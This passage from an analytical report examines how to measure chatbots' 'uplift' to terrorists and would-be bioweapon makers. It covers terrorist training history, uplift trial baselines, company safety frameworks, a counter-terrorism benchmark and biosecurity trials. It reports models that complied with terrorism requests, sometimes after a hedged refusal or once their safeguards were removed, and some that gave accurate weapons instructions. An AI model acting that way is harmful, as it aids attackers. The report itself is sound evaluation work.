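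Supporters of the Islamic State later shared instructions on the messaging app Telegram. The Program on Extremism, a research centre at George Washington University, examined 636 English-language channels and groups from 2017 and 2018 and identified sharing instructions as one of their main functions. *Trucks, Knives, Bombs, Whatever* (Clifford, 2018) covers 98 channels that carried instructional material. They averaged about 99 members each and contained 8,243 files in total. Official Islamic State instructions in English were scarce, so the administrators passed on material from other sources with little regard for its ideology. Members had plenty to download but, as with the older collections, still had to work out which material was any good.

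### Friends, trainers and camps

The most reliable teacher is someone who has done the work before, who can correct a beginner's mistakes as they happen and pass on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put in writing. Before 2001 al-Qaeda taught recruits in camps in Afghanistan, and two of the men who bombed London in July 2005 had trained in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan around 2004. The strategist Abu Mus'ab al-Suri wanted to move training out of the camps and into every house, and he recommended online manuals for this, but even he insisted that nobody should make live explosives without an experienced chemist to supervise.

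Plotters in Europe seem to have shared this preference for personal training. Stenersen cites Petter Nesser's research on how jihadist cells there had trained since the late 1990s, which found only one possible case, in 2008, of a cell that developed its capabilities purely online. Breivik was not a jihadist, but his attack three years later shows that learning this way is possible, even if rare.

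An experienced contact can also tell a beginner which ideas are hopeless. In 2001 Jose Padilla, an American member of al-Qaeda, proposed building a nuclear bomb from instructions on the internet. Al-Qaeda told him to carry out a conventional attack instead, which was more likely to succeed.

Good teachers are hard to find, and a beginner has no safe way to check who they are. In 2004 and 2005, a three-man cell in Ohio collected training videos and manuals because they wanted to fight American forces in Iraq. Stenersen concludes that they could neither absorb the material on their own nor judge its quality. One of them wanted to train new recruits with a video that was probably too advanced for any beginner. They turned to a former special forces soldier for training, but he was working undercover for the FBI, and a court convicted all three cell members in 2008.

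In this case the men had found the material but could not use it, so they needed a trainer. The trainer was an FBI informant, who exposed them. A chatbot might have taught them well enough that they didn't need a trainer, or it might have left them as confused as the videos did.

### What convicted terrorists did online

Individual cases do not show how common any of this is. *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) draws on news reports, court documents and other public records about 223 terrorists who were convicted in the United Kingdom, or died carrying out an attack there, from 1990 to 2014.

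| Evidence in public records that the person... | Share of the 223 |
|---|---|
| learned online about some aspect of the intended activity | 54% |
| found or downloaded extremist media | 44% |
| prepared for an attack with online resources | 32% |
| communicated with other radicals online | 29% |
| used online resources to overcome a hurdle in planning | 10% |
| chose a target after online research | 9% |
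| belonged to an attack cell | 83% |
| attended a terrorist training site | 22% |

Only half of the convictions concerned a planned attack, so the 32% who prepared online could make up nearly two-thirds of those who planned one. The true shares may also be higher than the table suggests. The researchers recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence of a behaviour, and journalists rarely report what somebody did not do.

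The 10% who got past a hurdle are the closest example in the data of uplift from the web, but nobody knows what they would have done if the web hadn't helped. They might have given up, asked a friend or gone to a library.

Offenders did not necessarily learn from what they downloaded. One had 17,779 computer files of ideological material, and Gill and colleagues suspect that many downloaded more than one person could read and understand.

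Since 2012 the share of offenders who learned online has risen to 76%, but the yearly number of offenders has not grown substantially. Earlier work on lone attackers by the same researchers also found that the internet changed how people learned but did not produce more attackers. This suggests that the internet partly replaced other sources. If so, the number who learned something online overstates what the internet added.

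People were also more likely to learn online when the task was harder. Among those who plotted an attack, the odds of having learned online were 3.34 times higher for those who used or planned to use a bomb than for the rest. People who chose unarmed assault were less likely to have learned online, presumably because they had less to learn. Online learning usually accompanied personal contact rather than replacing it. People who had learned online had 4.39 times higher odds of meeting other members of a network face to face than those who had not. The paper contradicts itself on lone attackers, who matter most for the debate about chatbots. Members of cells were more likely to learn online according to its summary, but lone attackers were more likely to do so according to its detailed results.

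*Identifying distinct types of internet use* (Schumann, Kenyon and Binder, 2025) uses better records, the confidential risk assessments of 377 people in England and Wales whose offences or radicalisation had involved the internet. Nearly all the assessments were based partly on interviews. Of these people, 109 had planned or carried out an attack, and the authorities had intercepted 78 of those 109 before they could complete it.

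The researchers grouped people by how they had used the internet. Of the 33 who had mainly looked for tactical information, such as attack methods and targets, 86% had planned or committed an attack. The figure was 30% for the 67 who had only read about ideology and extremist groups, and 21% for the 275 "active" users, who had posted propaganda or talked to fellow believers.

This does not mean that tactical information turns sympathisers into attackers, because people may have looked up methods and targets after they had already decided to attack. The active group also includes people who may never have considered an attack, because spreading terrorist propaganda is itself a crime in Britain. Besides the 33, another 48 people sought tactical information, but Schumann and colleagues counted them as active users because they had also posted or chatted.

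The assessments included a rating of each person's capability to commit a serious attack, which comes closer to showing whether people could use what they found. The tactical group scored higher on average than the active users. It also scored higher than those who had read only about ideology, but that gap could be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that the information itself made people more capable, and they point out that looking for it is risky. An earlier study of Islamic State supporters in the United States found that those who used the internet to plan attacks, spread propaganda or talk to each other were more likely to be known to the security services or to face arrest.

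Both datasets consist almost entirely of people the authorities caught. Someone who looked for instructions, got lost in 10,000 pages of manuals and dropped the idea does not appear in either. Such people may have the most to gain from a chatbot, and nobody knows how many there are.

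## Which baseline is the right one?

A would-be attacker without a chatbot might have only a search engine, or might also have manuals, a forum account or an experienced friend. The chatbot's uplift depends on which of these the attacker already has, so even a very large trial could not find a single "true" uplift.

### One chatbot, six comparisons

In a hypothetical trial, researchers give novices a week to finish a harmless but difficult task. Everyone in the treatment arm has a new chatbot and web search, and 60% finish. The researchers also run six control arms with different tools.

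| What the control arm has | Finished | Uplift in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | 58 | 30 |
| Web search without AI | 20% | 40 | 3 |
| Web search, manuals and forums | 30% | 30 | 2 |
| A human mentor | 80% | −20 | 0.75 |
| Last year's chatbot and web search | 57% | 3 | 1.05 |
| An open-weight model and web search | 50% | 10 | 1.2 |

From the same trial, a campaigner could correctly report that the chatbot triples a novice's chance of success, and the company could correctly reply that it raises the chance by only 5%.

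The arm with no tools shows how much the novices already knew. Almost all attackers have internet access, so comparing the chatbot with this arm counts everything a search would have found as uplift from the chatbot.

Comparing the chatbot arm with the web search arm shows what the chatbot adds for someone who would otherwise have searched Google. That baseline fits an impulsive teenager better than a committed plotter, who may have spent months in extremist channels and downloaded whatever was there. Manuals and forums are a better baseline for the plotter, although the result would depend on which manuals the researchers picked, because manuals vary so much in quality. A plotter who starts using a chatbot would still have the manuals, so researchers would have to give them to both arms to measure what the chatbot adds.

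The comparison with a mentor shows whether a chatbot can replace a person. Most novices could never have found a mentor, so for them the relevant figure is still the 40-point gain over web search, not the minus 20. But a chatbot that came close to a mentor would be worrying, because good trainers are so hard to find. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold of this kind for new types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

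Last year's chatbot is the right baseline for measuring what changes when a company releases one more model. To measure how much the company can still prevent, the better baseline is an open-weight model already in circulation, because nobody can recall it. In the invented trial, half the novices would finish using the open-weight model even if every company shut down its chatbots, so perfect safeguards on the new one could lower the success rate by at most ten points. This assumes that a novice would find the open-weight model, get it running and remove its refusals. Researchers could test that assumption by having the control arm do all three without help.

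### The moving baseline

Google and its competitors now show AI-written summaries above many search results, so a novice who has never opened a chatbot may still be reading a language model's answers. A baseline of "web search without AI" therefore no longer matches ordinary web search. Researchers who want a control arm without AI have to block the summaries as well as the chatbots, and even then AI will have written some of the web pages in the results.

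Researchers have to block the AI summaries in search results if they want to measure the total effect of generative AI. If they instead want to know what a person gains by opening a chatbot rather than the usual search page, blocking the summaries would exaggerate the gain. But a control group that keeps the summaries will do better whenever the search company improves them, so a chatbot's measured uplift could fall to zero even while attackers get more help from AI than before.

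Researchers also can't fully recreate the web of a few years ago, because pages have disappeared and new ones have replaced them. Volunteers who have relied on chatbots for years may be worse at searching than they once were, which would lower the control group's results and make the chatbot's uplift look larger.

If researchers compare each model only with the one before, a large total rise can go unreported. Suppose 4% of novices can complete a task with web search, and each new model raises the success rate by a fifth. After nine models the rate is almost 21%, more than five times the starting rate, though no single model raised it by more than 3.5 points. The total rise exceeds both the Amazon study's ten-point minimum and Vaccaro and colleagues' example of a fivefold increase, but none of the nine steps is close to either.

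A trial would probably miss the early steps. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. To have that chance of detecting the first step, from 4% to 4.8%, researchers would need about 17,000 people in each arm. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had 153 people in total.

### The case for comparing with current tools

A company deciding whether to release one more model still has good reason to compare it with the tools people already have, since people would keep last year's model even if the company held back the new one. In the invented trial, holding back the new model would prevent three points of uplift rather than 40, and the company has to weigh those three points against the good the model would do for everyone else. A baseline fixed in the past is little help with this decision, because once one model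 has clearly passed it, nearly every later model will too, including one barely better than its predecessor.

An older model is the right baseline only if it would stay available. If the same company runs both models, it could also tighten the safeguards on the older one, which would then no longer set the baseline. The two models also have to be tested under the same conditions. If researchers remove the new model's refusals but leave the older one's in place, part of the difference in their results will come from the refusals.

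The larger problem is that every company can justify releasing a model by pointing to a competitor's that is nearly as capable. The competitor then uses that release to justify its next model. Each company can truthfully report that its model added very little uplift, even as the total uplift available to terrorists keeps growing.

Researchers can measure both the total uplift and the new chatbot's share of it by running three arms: one without AI, one with last year's chatbot and one with the new chatbot. In the invented trial, the completion rates for these arms are 20%, 57% and 60% respectively. Of the 40 points of uplift over search, 37 were already available and the new model adds three. The release decision should rest on those three points. The other 37 matter for everything else, such as how closely shops and police need to watch for plotters and whether companies should tighten the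 safeguards on models they have already released.

Nobody could run such a trial for every new version. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with a model's scores on standard public tests, and forecasting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks or when a forecast passed a preset limit. The forecasts would show the accumulated rise if all the past trials had used a control arm without AI. If some had used search with summaries and others had used last year's chatbot, the forecasts would combine uplift measured against different baselines.

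### What the AI companies compare with

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that describes the capabilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's main one is its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The company wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

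| Framework | Point of comparison | Kinds of misuse with their own threshold or tier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Tools available in 2021 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, Governance | Public information and search engines for the lowest CBRN tier, tools of 2021 for the next | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks |
| Google | A world without generative AI | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
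| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023 for new types of weapon, nothing specified for known types | Chemical and biological weapons |

OpenAI's and Google's reference points are similar because hardly anyone used generative AI for research in 2021. Both count the accumulated help from successive models. OpenAI's baseline is fixed to the tools of 2021, while Google's can improve as the rest of the web does. Anthropic's 2023 reference point excludes any help that models already gave that year. This probably makes little difference for weapons that only a few hundred specialists could design. For known weapons, Anthropic's threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and a tester has to decide what to compare that help with.

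Google also has a rule to guard against the problem of small steps. Google fully assesses each new frontier model before its first public release. For later versions, it looks for material improvements since the last version it fully assessed, which may be several versions back. Small improvements can therefore add up until they trigger a new assessment, although Google decides what counts as material. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments against two CBRN thresholds. One is for severe harm, and a lower one, which Google added in April 2026, is for harm that is significant but not severe.

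These fixed reference points determine whether a model counts as dangerous. When the companies decide what to do about a dangerous model, all three allow themselves to consider what else is on the market:

- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company.
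- Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If they are similarly capable and poorly protected, it regards the marginal risk of its own release as probably low.
- Anthropic must explain how its models compare with competitors' if it relies on a marginal-risk argument while the risk from the whole industry is high. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve.

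Anthropic's previous, stricter policy committed it to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in its 2026 rewrite, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but dropping the commitment also makes it easier for the total risk to grow through many small additions. OpenAI's promise to remain more careful than a laxer competitor does not prevent this either, because the competitor can keep lowering its standards. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small at least makes the total harder to overlook.

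None of the four documents has a threshold for conventional terrorism, such as bombings, shootings or vehicle attacks. One reason is scale. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and few conventional attacks come close to that. But OpenAI's governance framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths, a threshold the Oklahoma City bombing passed with 168, yet it has no tier for bombs or firearms.

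Another reason may be that conventional attacks are not new. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not already produce the same outcome. People carried out bombings long before 2021, but the company applies this test to a particular kind of attacker, scale and cost. A chatbot that let an incompetent loner build a bomb that once took a trained cell could therefore meet this test, though the attack would probably still be too small to count as severe.

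The companies' ordinary rules still forbid help with a bombing, and their chatbots are supposed to refuse it. But no framework sets a threshold for such help, so none specifies what a tester should compare it with.

### Whose skill, how much time, how much money

Two trials that use web search as the baseline can reach different results if other conditions differ, such as how much time participants have. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers set these conditions in advance and, where possible, vary them. Otherwise a team could choose the time limit that gave the result it wanted.

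The companies' frameworks differ on how much skill they assume. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. Many would-be attackers have neither. More skill raises the baseline, which leaves less for a chatbot to add, but it also helps a person understand the chatbot's answers and notice its mistakes. Uplift could therefore be largest for someone with moderate skill, who can use the help and still needs it.

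A short time limit usually favours the chatbot. If 40% of people finish a task within a day with a chatbot and 10% finish with search, the uplift is 30 percentage points. After a month the figures might be 65% and 60%, because most of the searchers have caught up. Both results are useful, but the first applies to someone acting on an impulse and the second to someone as patient as Breivik, who claimed to have searched for 200 hours. OpenAI's baseline of "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021 does not settle which time limit to use, because people with unlimited access to a tool may still have little time to use it.

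Money can buy courses, equipment, better materials and sometimes an expert's time. Google sets its CBRN thresholds for people with low to medium resources. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons describes a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. Such a team has a much higher baseline than a lone attacker with a few hundred dollars.

Researchers also have to decide whether participants may ask other people for help. If the control group can't, the study will credit the chatbot with help that a friend or a forum would have given. If participants may ask anyone anything, the baseline is too high, because a plotter can't ask a chemistry teacher to check a plan for an attack. A fairer rule might let participants ask strangers online but forbid them to explain what the work is for. They would then get some of the help available to a careful plotter,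 along with the wrong answers and long waits.

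## What happened when terrorism requests were compared with web search?

The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, a standard set of requests for measuring how far AI models will help a terrorist, uses web search as its baseline. Most tests of models' willingness to help have no baseline. Tech Against Terrorism launched the benchmark on 1 July with the announcement *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), which reports that about a third of the responses in a pilot gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

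The benchmark's comparison with web search is a more important novelty than its focus on terrorist and extremist misuse. The organisation calls the benchmark the first built specifically for such misuse, but that is debatable because *XGUARD* (2025) had already introduced 3,840 prompts for testing whether models produce extremist content and a scale for rating how dangerous the answers are.

### How the pilot worked

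The testers listed about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them on 27 models. Four models were closed, meaning that people can use them only through the developer's service, and 23 were open-weight. Two of the open-weight models were copies whose safeguards other people had removed. The testers sent each model every request once, in English, without asking follow-up questions or retrying refused requests.

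The announcement refers to almost 2,500 prompts, while Adam Hadley, the organisation's executive director, refers to nearly 2,500 graded responses. Both can be right, since each prompt got one response, but there must have been far fewer different questions. If all 27 models received the same set, each answered about 90 prompts. The testers wrote each request in three versions that gave different reasons for asking, so 90 prompts would be about 30 separate requests, or little more than one for each type of misuse. The result for any one type may therefore depend on how the testers worded a single question.

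Hadley describes the search comparison as follows:

1. Take the request that the model received.
2. Have an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps by itself, run equivalent web searches.
3. Put together what a competent person would find in public sources in a comparable time.
4. Grade the difference between that material and the model's answer.

For CBRN requests, graders must also consider whether the answer is accurate, because by Hadley's definition confident nonsense gives no uplift.

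Suppose someone asks for a plan to restore a neglected orchard. The agent finds good pages on pruning, soil and pests, and the chatbot gives the same advice but adds a month-by-month schedule. The grader then has to decide whether the schedule is a real gain or something the reader could have worked out in ten minutes, and two sensible graders could disagree.

### What "a third of responses" means

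The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content, which the testers call hedged compliance. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that 32% of responses were usable, so about three-quarters of those that were not full refusals counted as usable.

That 32% is a surprisingly large share of responses if the testers had already subtracted what a search would find. The models complied with 17% of the requests in one of the three versions and 42% in another. If the remaining version fell somewhere between and all three were equally common, the models complied with between 25% and 34% of requests overall. Nearly every answer in which a model complied would then have had to beat a web search. Much of what terrorists want to know is public, so a search would probably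 match many of those answers.

The models may really have done that well, since a single organised answer is often more useful than a dozen web pages. The graders may also have counted small improvements as uplift. Or the testers may have run the full search comparison on only some of the responses and judged the rest by whether they looked useful. Hadley and the announcement both describe the 32% as help beyond what search provides, which suggests that the testers compared every response, but neither gives the number compared. DW describes the same 32% as "genuinely usable" information. Until the number of responses compared with search is known, the figure is better evidence of how often models give useful answers than of how often they give more help than search.

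The 32% figure may also overstate the problem with ordinary chatbots, because it may include the two models without safeguards, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If it does, and all their compliant answers counted as usable, the average for the other 25 models was about 27%.

Hadley ties a narrower result more explicitly to the search comparison. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond publicly available information, and nine of those gave actionable, technically accurate instructions. The other 12 never went beyond public information. Models refused only about a third of requests about improvised chemical weapons, so if each model got the same number of these requests, at most about nine models can have refused them all. At least a few of the 12 must therefore have answered some requests without adding to what was public,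 so the comparison ruled out some answers that a test of willingness would have counted as dangerous.

"At least one" is an easy condition to meet, though. Suppose each model received 25 requests about these weapons and each answer had a 3% chance of being graded above the public level. About 14 of the 27 models would then have at least one such answer. Graders could get 3% of grades wrong, so the result depends heavily on how good the grading was. The nine models with accurate instructions are harder to attribute to grading mistakes, if someone qualified checked those instructions.

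An answer can also beat the agent's search and still be publicly available, because the agent may have missed a textbook that contains the same instructions. The announcement's wording, "beyond what is easily found by web search", fits the method better than Hadley's claim that the answers exceeded what is publicly available.

The figure of about a third in DW's article refers to responses, although the article's opening suggests that about a third of AI chatbots might help extremists. A plotter would have to find the right chatbot if a third of them helped and the rest refused, but could get help from almost any chatbot by asking repeatedly if each one helped a third of the time. The pilot is closer to the second case, since more than half the models gave at least one answer about weapons that the graders placed above the public level.

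Refusal rates for different subjects also need a baseline. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives and similar weapons. Tech Against Terrorism treats this as a gap in the safeguards. It may be one, but most people already know how to use a knife, so refusing those requests probably prevents much less than refusing requests about explosives.

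### The graders and the search agent

Neither Hadley's description of the method nor the announcement identifies the graders or makes clear whether they were people or AI models. Both leave out whether the graders knew which text came from the chatbot and how often two graders agreed on the same response. Researchers normally check agreement by having two people grade a sample separately. That check matters more than usual in this benchmark because the graders had to judge the size of a gap between two texts instead of marking an answer right or wrong.

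Tech Against Terrorism paid for the benchmark, so no AI company had financial influence over the results. But the organisation has an interest in the benchmark's success, because it offers to build its list of misuses into developers' own testing. Publishing a sample of paired grades, without the dangerous text, would let outsiders judge the grading.

The search agent could bias the estimated uplift in either direction. If it runs on a model with safeguards, it may avoid the most dangerous pages or refuse to summarise them, which would make the baseline too low and the uplift too large. But a good agent can also read dozens of pages in a few minutes and combine them better than most people, which would make the baseline too high for an impulsive teenager. The phrase "a comparable time" is also ambiguous. A chatbot answers within seconds, and nobody can learn much from a search engine that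 quickly, so the testers must have allowed more time for the search. Many of the grades could depend on whether they allowed ten minutes or three hours.

An ordinary web search may also miss the manuals that extremists share and the material in closed forums and messaging channels. For a plotter who already uses those sources, part of the measured uplift may consist of information they already have.

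Hadley calls every figure in the pilot a lower bound, because a real user could ask follow-up questions and try again after a refusal. This is reasonable for the amount of help a model would give, but it does not follow for uplift, which is the difference between that help and what the user could find by searching. A real user could also keep searching, so persistence would raise both amounts, and the difference could widen or narrow.

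### Two texts and no reader

Nobody in the pilot used the chatbot's answer or the search results for a task, so the benchmark can show that one text is more complete or better organised than another, but not whether a person would get further with it. AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, says the gold standard for judging helpfulness is a study that measures how much AI improves people's performance, but notes that such studies are slow and expensive.

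A text comparison could overstate uplift if novices cannot act on the better text, or understate it because they can ask a chatbot to explain its answer. Testing people is more reliable than guessing how well terrorists would use the tools. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticise terrorism research for tending to portray extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology.

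The great advantage of comparing texts is cost, because an agent can repeat the same searches for as many models as the testers like.

### The October results

By October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scores below 90 out of 100 on the organisation's benchmarks.

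| | July pilot | October results |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 27 | More than 130 |
| Requests per model | Probably about 90 | Hundreds |
| Unit in the headline | Responses | Models |
| Headline result | About a third gave usable uplift | Three in five failed |

The two headlines measure different things, so the rise from a third to three in five does not mean that models became more dangerous between July and October. The new rule is also very strict. A model that gives complete answers to only one in 200 requests about mass-casualty subjects would still fail a test with 200 such requests about 63% of the time. Strictness makes sense for safeguards, since an attacker may need only one good answer.

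As a measure of uplift, the rule seems to be a step backwards from July. A model fails if it gives a complete, specific answer, even if the same answer is on the first page of a Google search. The score out of 100 could still take search into account, but The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports the results without mentioning a search comparison. Hadley has argued that a benchmark should measure a model's willingness to help separately from the uplift its help would give. A single pass or fail result combines the two, or perhaps measures only willingness.

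In the October results, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after someone had removed its safeguards. Every other model without safeguards also failed. As with the altered Llama 2 in the 2023 hackathon, the scores show the effect of removing the safeguards, but not whether the model is more useful to an attacker than a search engine. Small models also tend to make more factual mistakes than large ones, so many of the altered model's answers may be wrong, and a comparison with search that checks accuracy would be especially informative.

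The organisation also counted more than 29,000 online repositories advertising models without safeguards. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence of terrorist or extremist groups using the models it had tested. Meta replied that its models go through safety evaluations and that its policies prohibit harmful uses.

Some coverage also misreported these results. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, claimed in the headline of *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* that three in five models without safeguards failed. In fact, all of those models failed, and three in five was the failure rate for the whole sample.

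### Hadley's answer to the search-engine objection

The usual objection to warnings about chatbots is that a motivated person could find the same information with a search engine. Hadley partly accepts this, telling DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but thinks the objection leaves out three kinds of help. A chatbot can privately rework public material for one user and add technical detail, coach and encourage that user for as long as the conversation lasts, and give many pieces of help that are each too small to matter but together make an attack more likely.

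The July pilot tests part of the claim about reworking material, since its graders compared one organised answer with search results. It does not test how well a chatbot adapts its help to a particular person, because a single question reveals little about who is asking. Hadley also says that chatbots let people with little time or ability get further, faster, but the pilot could not check this because it had no human participants.

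The pilot could not test coaching, because a coach has to respond to what the learner does next and the testers never sent a second message. A better baseline for coaching than web search would be the human help it replaces. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers used to get support from "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted them on social media and urged them to attack. Dass says lone attackers now go to chatbots for that support to some extent. He doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more numerous, but expects more of them to involve AI in some way.

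The arithmetic behind the claim about small gains is sound. Suppose a plot has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and any failure ends it. The plot succeeds about 11% of the time. If a chatbot raises the chance at each step to 84%, which few graders would call a large improvement, the plot succeeds about 17% of the time. But small losses also compound, so if the chatbot's mistakes lower the chance at each step to 76%, the plot succeeds only about 6% of the time. Hadley's argument therefore shows why small effects are worth measuring, but the pilot cannot show whether they help or hinder the plotter overall.

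Some of Hadley's examples have little to do with information. A chatbot might talk someone out of a last hesitation, or just take the plan seriously when nobody else would. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, told DW that chatbots can speed up the path to violence by validating a person's grievances. She also said there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists.

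Hadley plans to add longer conversations to later versions of the benchmark. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are also building a test around long conversations. According to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, AI will simulate the conversations, including some that glorify terrorist attacks. The test could show whether a chatbot encourages violence as a conversation goes on, though a simulated user has no real hesitation for the chatbot to overcome.

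## What did biosecurity trials with a control group find?

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot compared a chatbot's answers with web search results, but nobody tried to use either. Biosecurity researchers have run trials with human participants since 2023. In most of the recent trials, chatbots clearly helped people with biology tasks on paper or on a computer. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with chatbots were no more likely to finish the work than the control group, though the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit.

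### How a randomised uplift trial works

In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign people to a control group with only the internet or a treatment group with the internet and one or more chatbots. Both groups do the same tasks with the same amount of time, and graders mark the results without knowing which group produced them. The researchers then compare the groups and calculate a margin of error.

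Blind grading matters because an expert who expects AI to be dangerous might give a plan a higher score after learning that a chatbot helped with it. Blinding works well for a tube of cells, which looks the same whoever grew it, but less well for written answers, because graders may recognise a chatbot's style. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people with AI wrote answers that were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect how hard they try.

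The margin of error shows how much of the result could be luck. Suppose each group has 75 people, and 30 finish the task with the chatbot and 20 without it. The uplift is 13 percentage points, with a margin of error (the 95% confidence interval) that runs from about −2 to 28. The chatbot might make no difference, or it might double the success rate. Researchers would call this result "not statistically significant" because the interval includes zero. The best estimate is still 13 points, though people often take that phrase to mean that there was no effect.

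Researchers who measure 20 outcomes can also mislead others, or themselves, by reporting only the most striking one. Careful teams therefore publicly register their main outcome before they see the results.

### Attack plans with the models of 2023

In 2023 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 teams play attackers planning a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned the teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, then compared how viable their plans were. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the results.

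Gupta and colleagues note in their review of earlier trials that the difference was not significant (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least this large 64% of the time. RAND tested two models. Teams with one of them scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. The teams with models used the public versions, and some ran into refusals.

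RAND concluded in its press release that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024) objected that this may overstate the result, because the exercise tested only whether people could produce a plan. Another reason for caution is that, with 15 teams divided between the conditions, only a very large effect would have stood out.

OpenAI published a bigger trial in the same month. It had recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The experts' version had fewer safeguards than the public one. (Gupta and colleagues wrongly describe OpenAI's evaluation as having no control group.) Participants had five hours for five written tasks that followed the stages of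 creating a biological threat, and graders scored their answers from 0 to 10.

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which was not large enough to be conclusive.

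An online discussion of the trial was headed *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, which goes further than the data allow. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) quotes OpenAI itself as saying that GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong statistical methods and that a more ordinary test would have found a significant effect. Choosing a test is difficult partly because a trial with two groups, five tasks and several kinds of score allows dozens of comparisons. If a chatbot has no effect, about one comparison in 20 will still look significant by chance. Researchers can guard against this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, but this makes them more likely to miss real effects.

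The experts' gain was 0.88 points out of ten whichever test is used. The choice of test affects only how confident anyone should be that the gain was real, and 25 people in each arm are too few to settle that. If experts' scores typically differed from their arm's average by two points, the confidence interval for the gain would run from about −0.3 to 2. Marcus was therefore right that the trial could have missed a real effect. "At most a mild uplift" is also hard to defend, because a gain of two points out of ten would be more than mild.

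### Anthropic's trials

With each major new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the company's safety tests. Some of these tests are uplift trials, and in the early ones novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without Claude. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that the trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, found notable uplift. Partly because of this result, Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model. The finding is more believable because it went against the company's commercial interest.

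The trials were very small, however, with as few as eight to ten participants. Even with ten people in each group, if scores out of 100 typically differed from the average by 20 points, the margin of error for the measured uplift would be about 19 points either way. Anthropic also reported in March 2025 that even the highest-scoring plan in one of its trials contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

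Anthropic's later trials tested specialists writing laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) instead of novices planning an acquisition. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports that biologists with PhD-level training scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone on a difficult virology protocol. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial with 33 participants, in which the scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without. That difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

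The newer result is a ratio of 1.73, lower than the 1.97 for the older model, but this does not mean that the newer model helped less. When the control arm scores 0.37 out of 1, even perfect answers from the treatment arm would give a ratio of only 2.7. The maximum possible ratio falls as specialists get better at the task without AI.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

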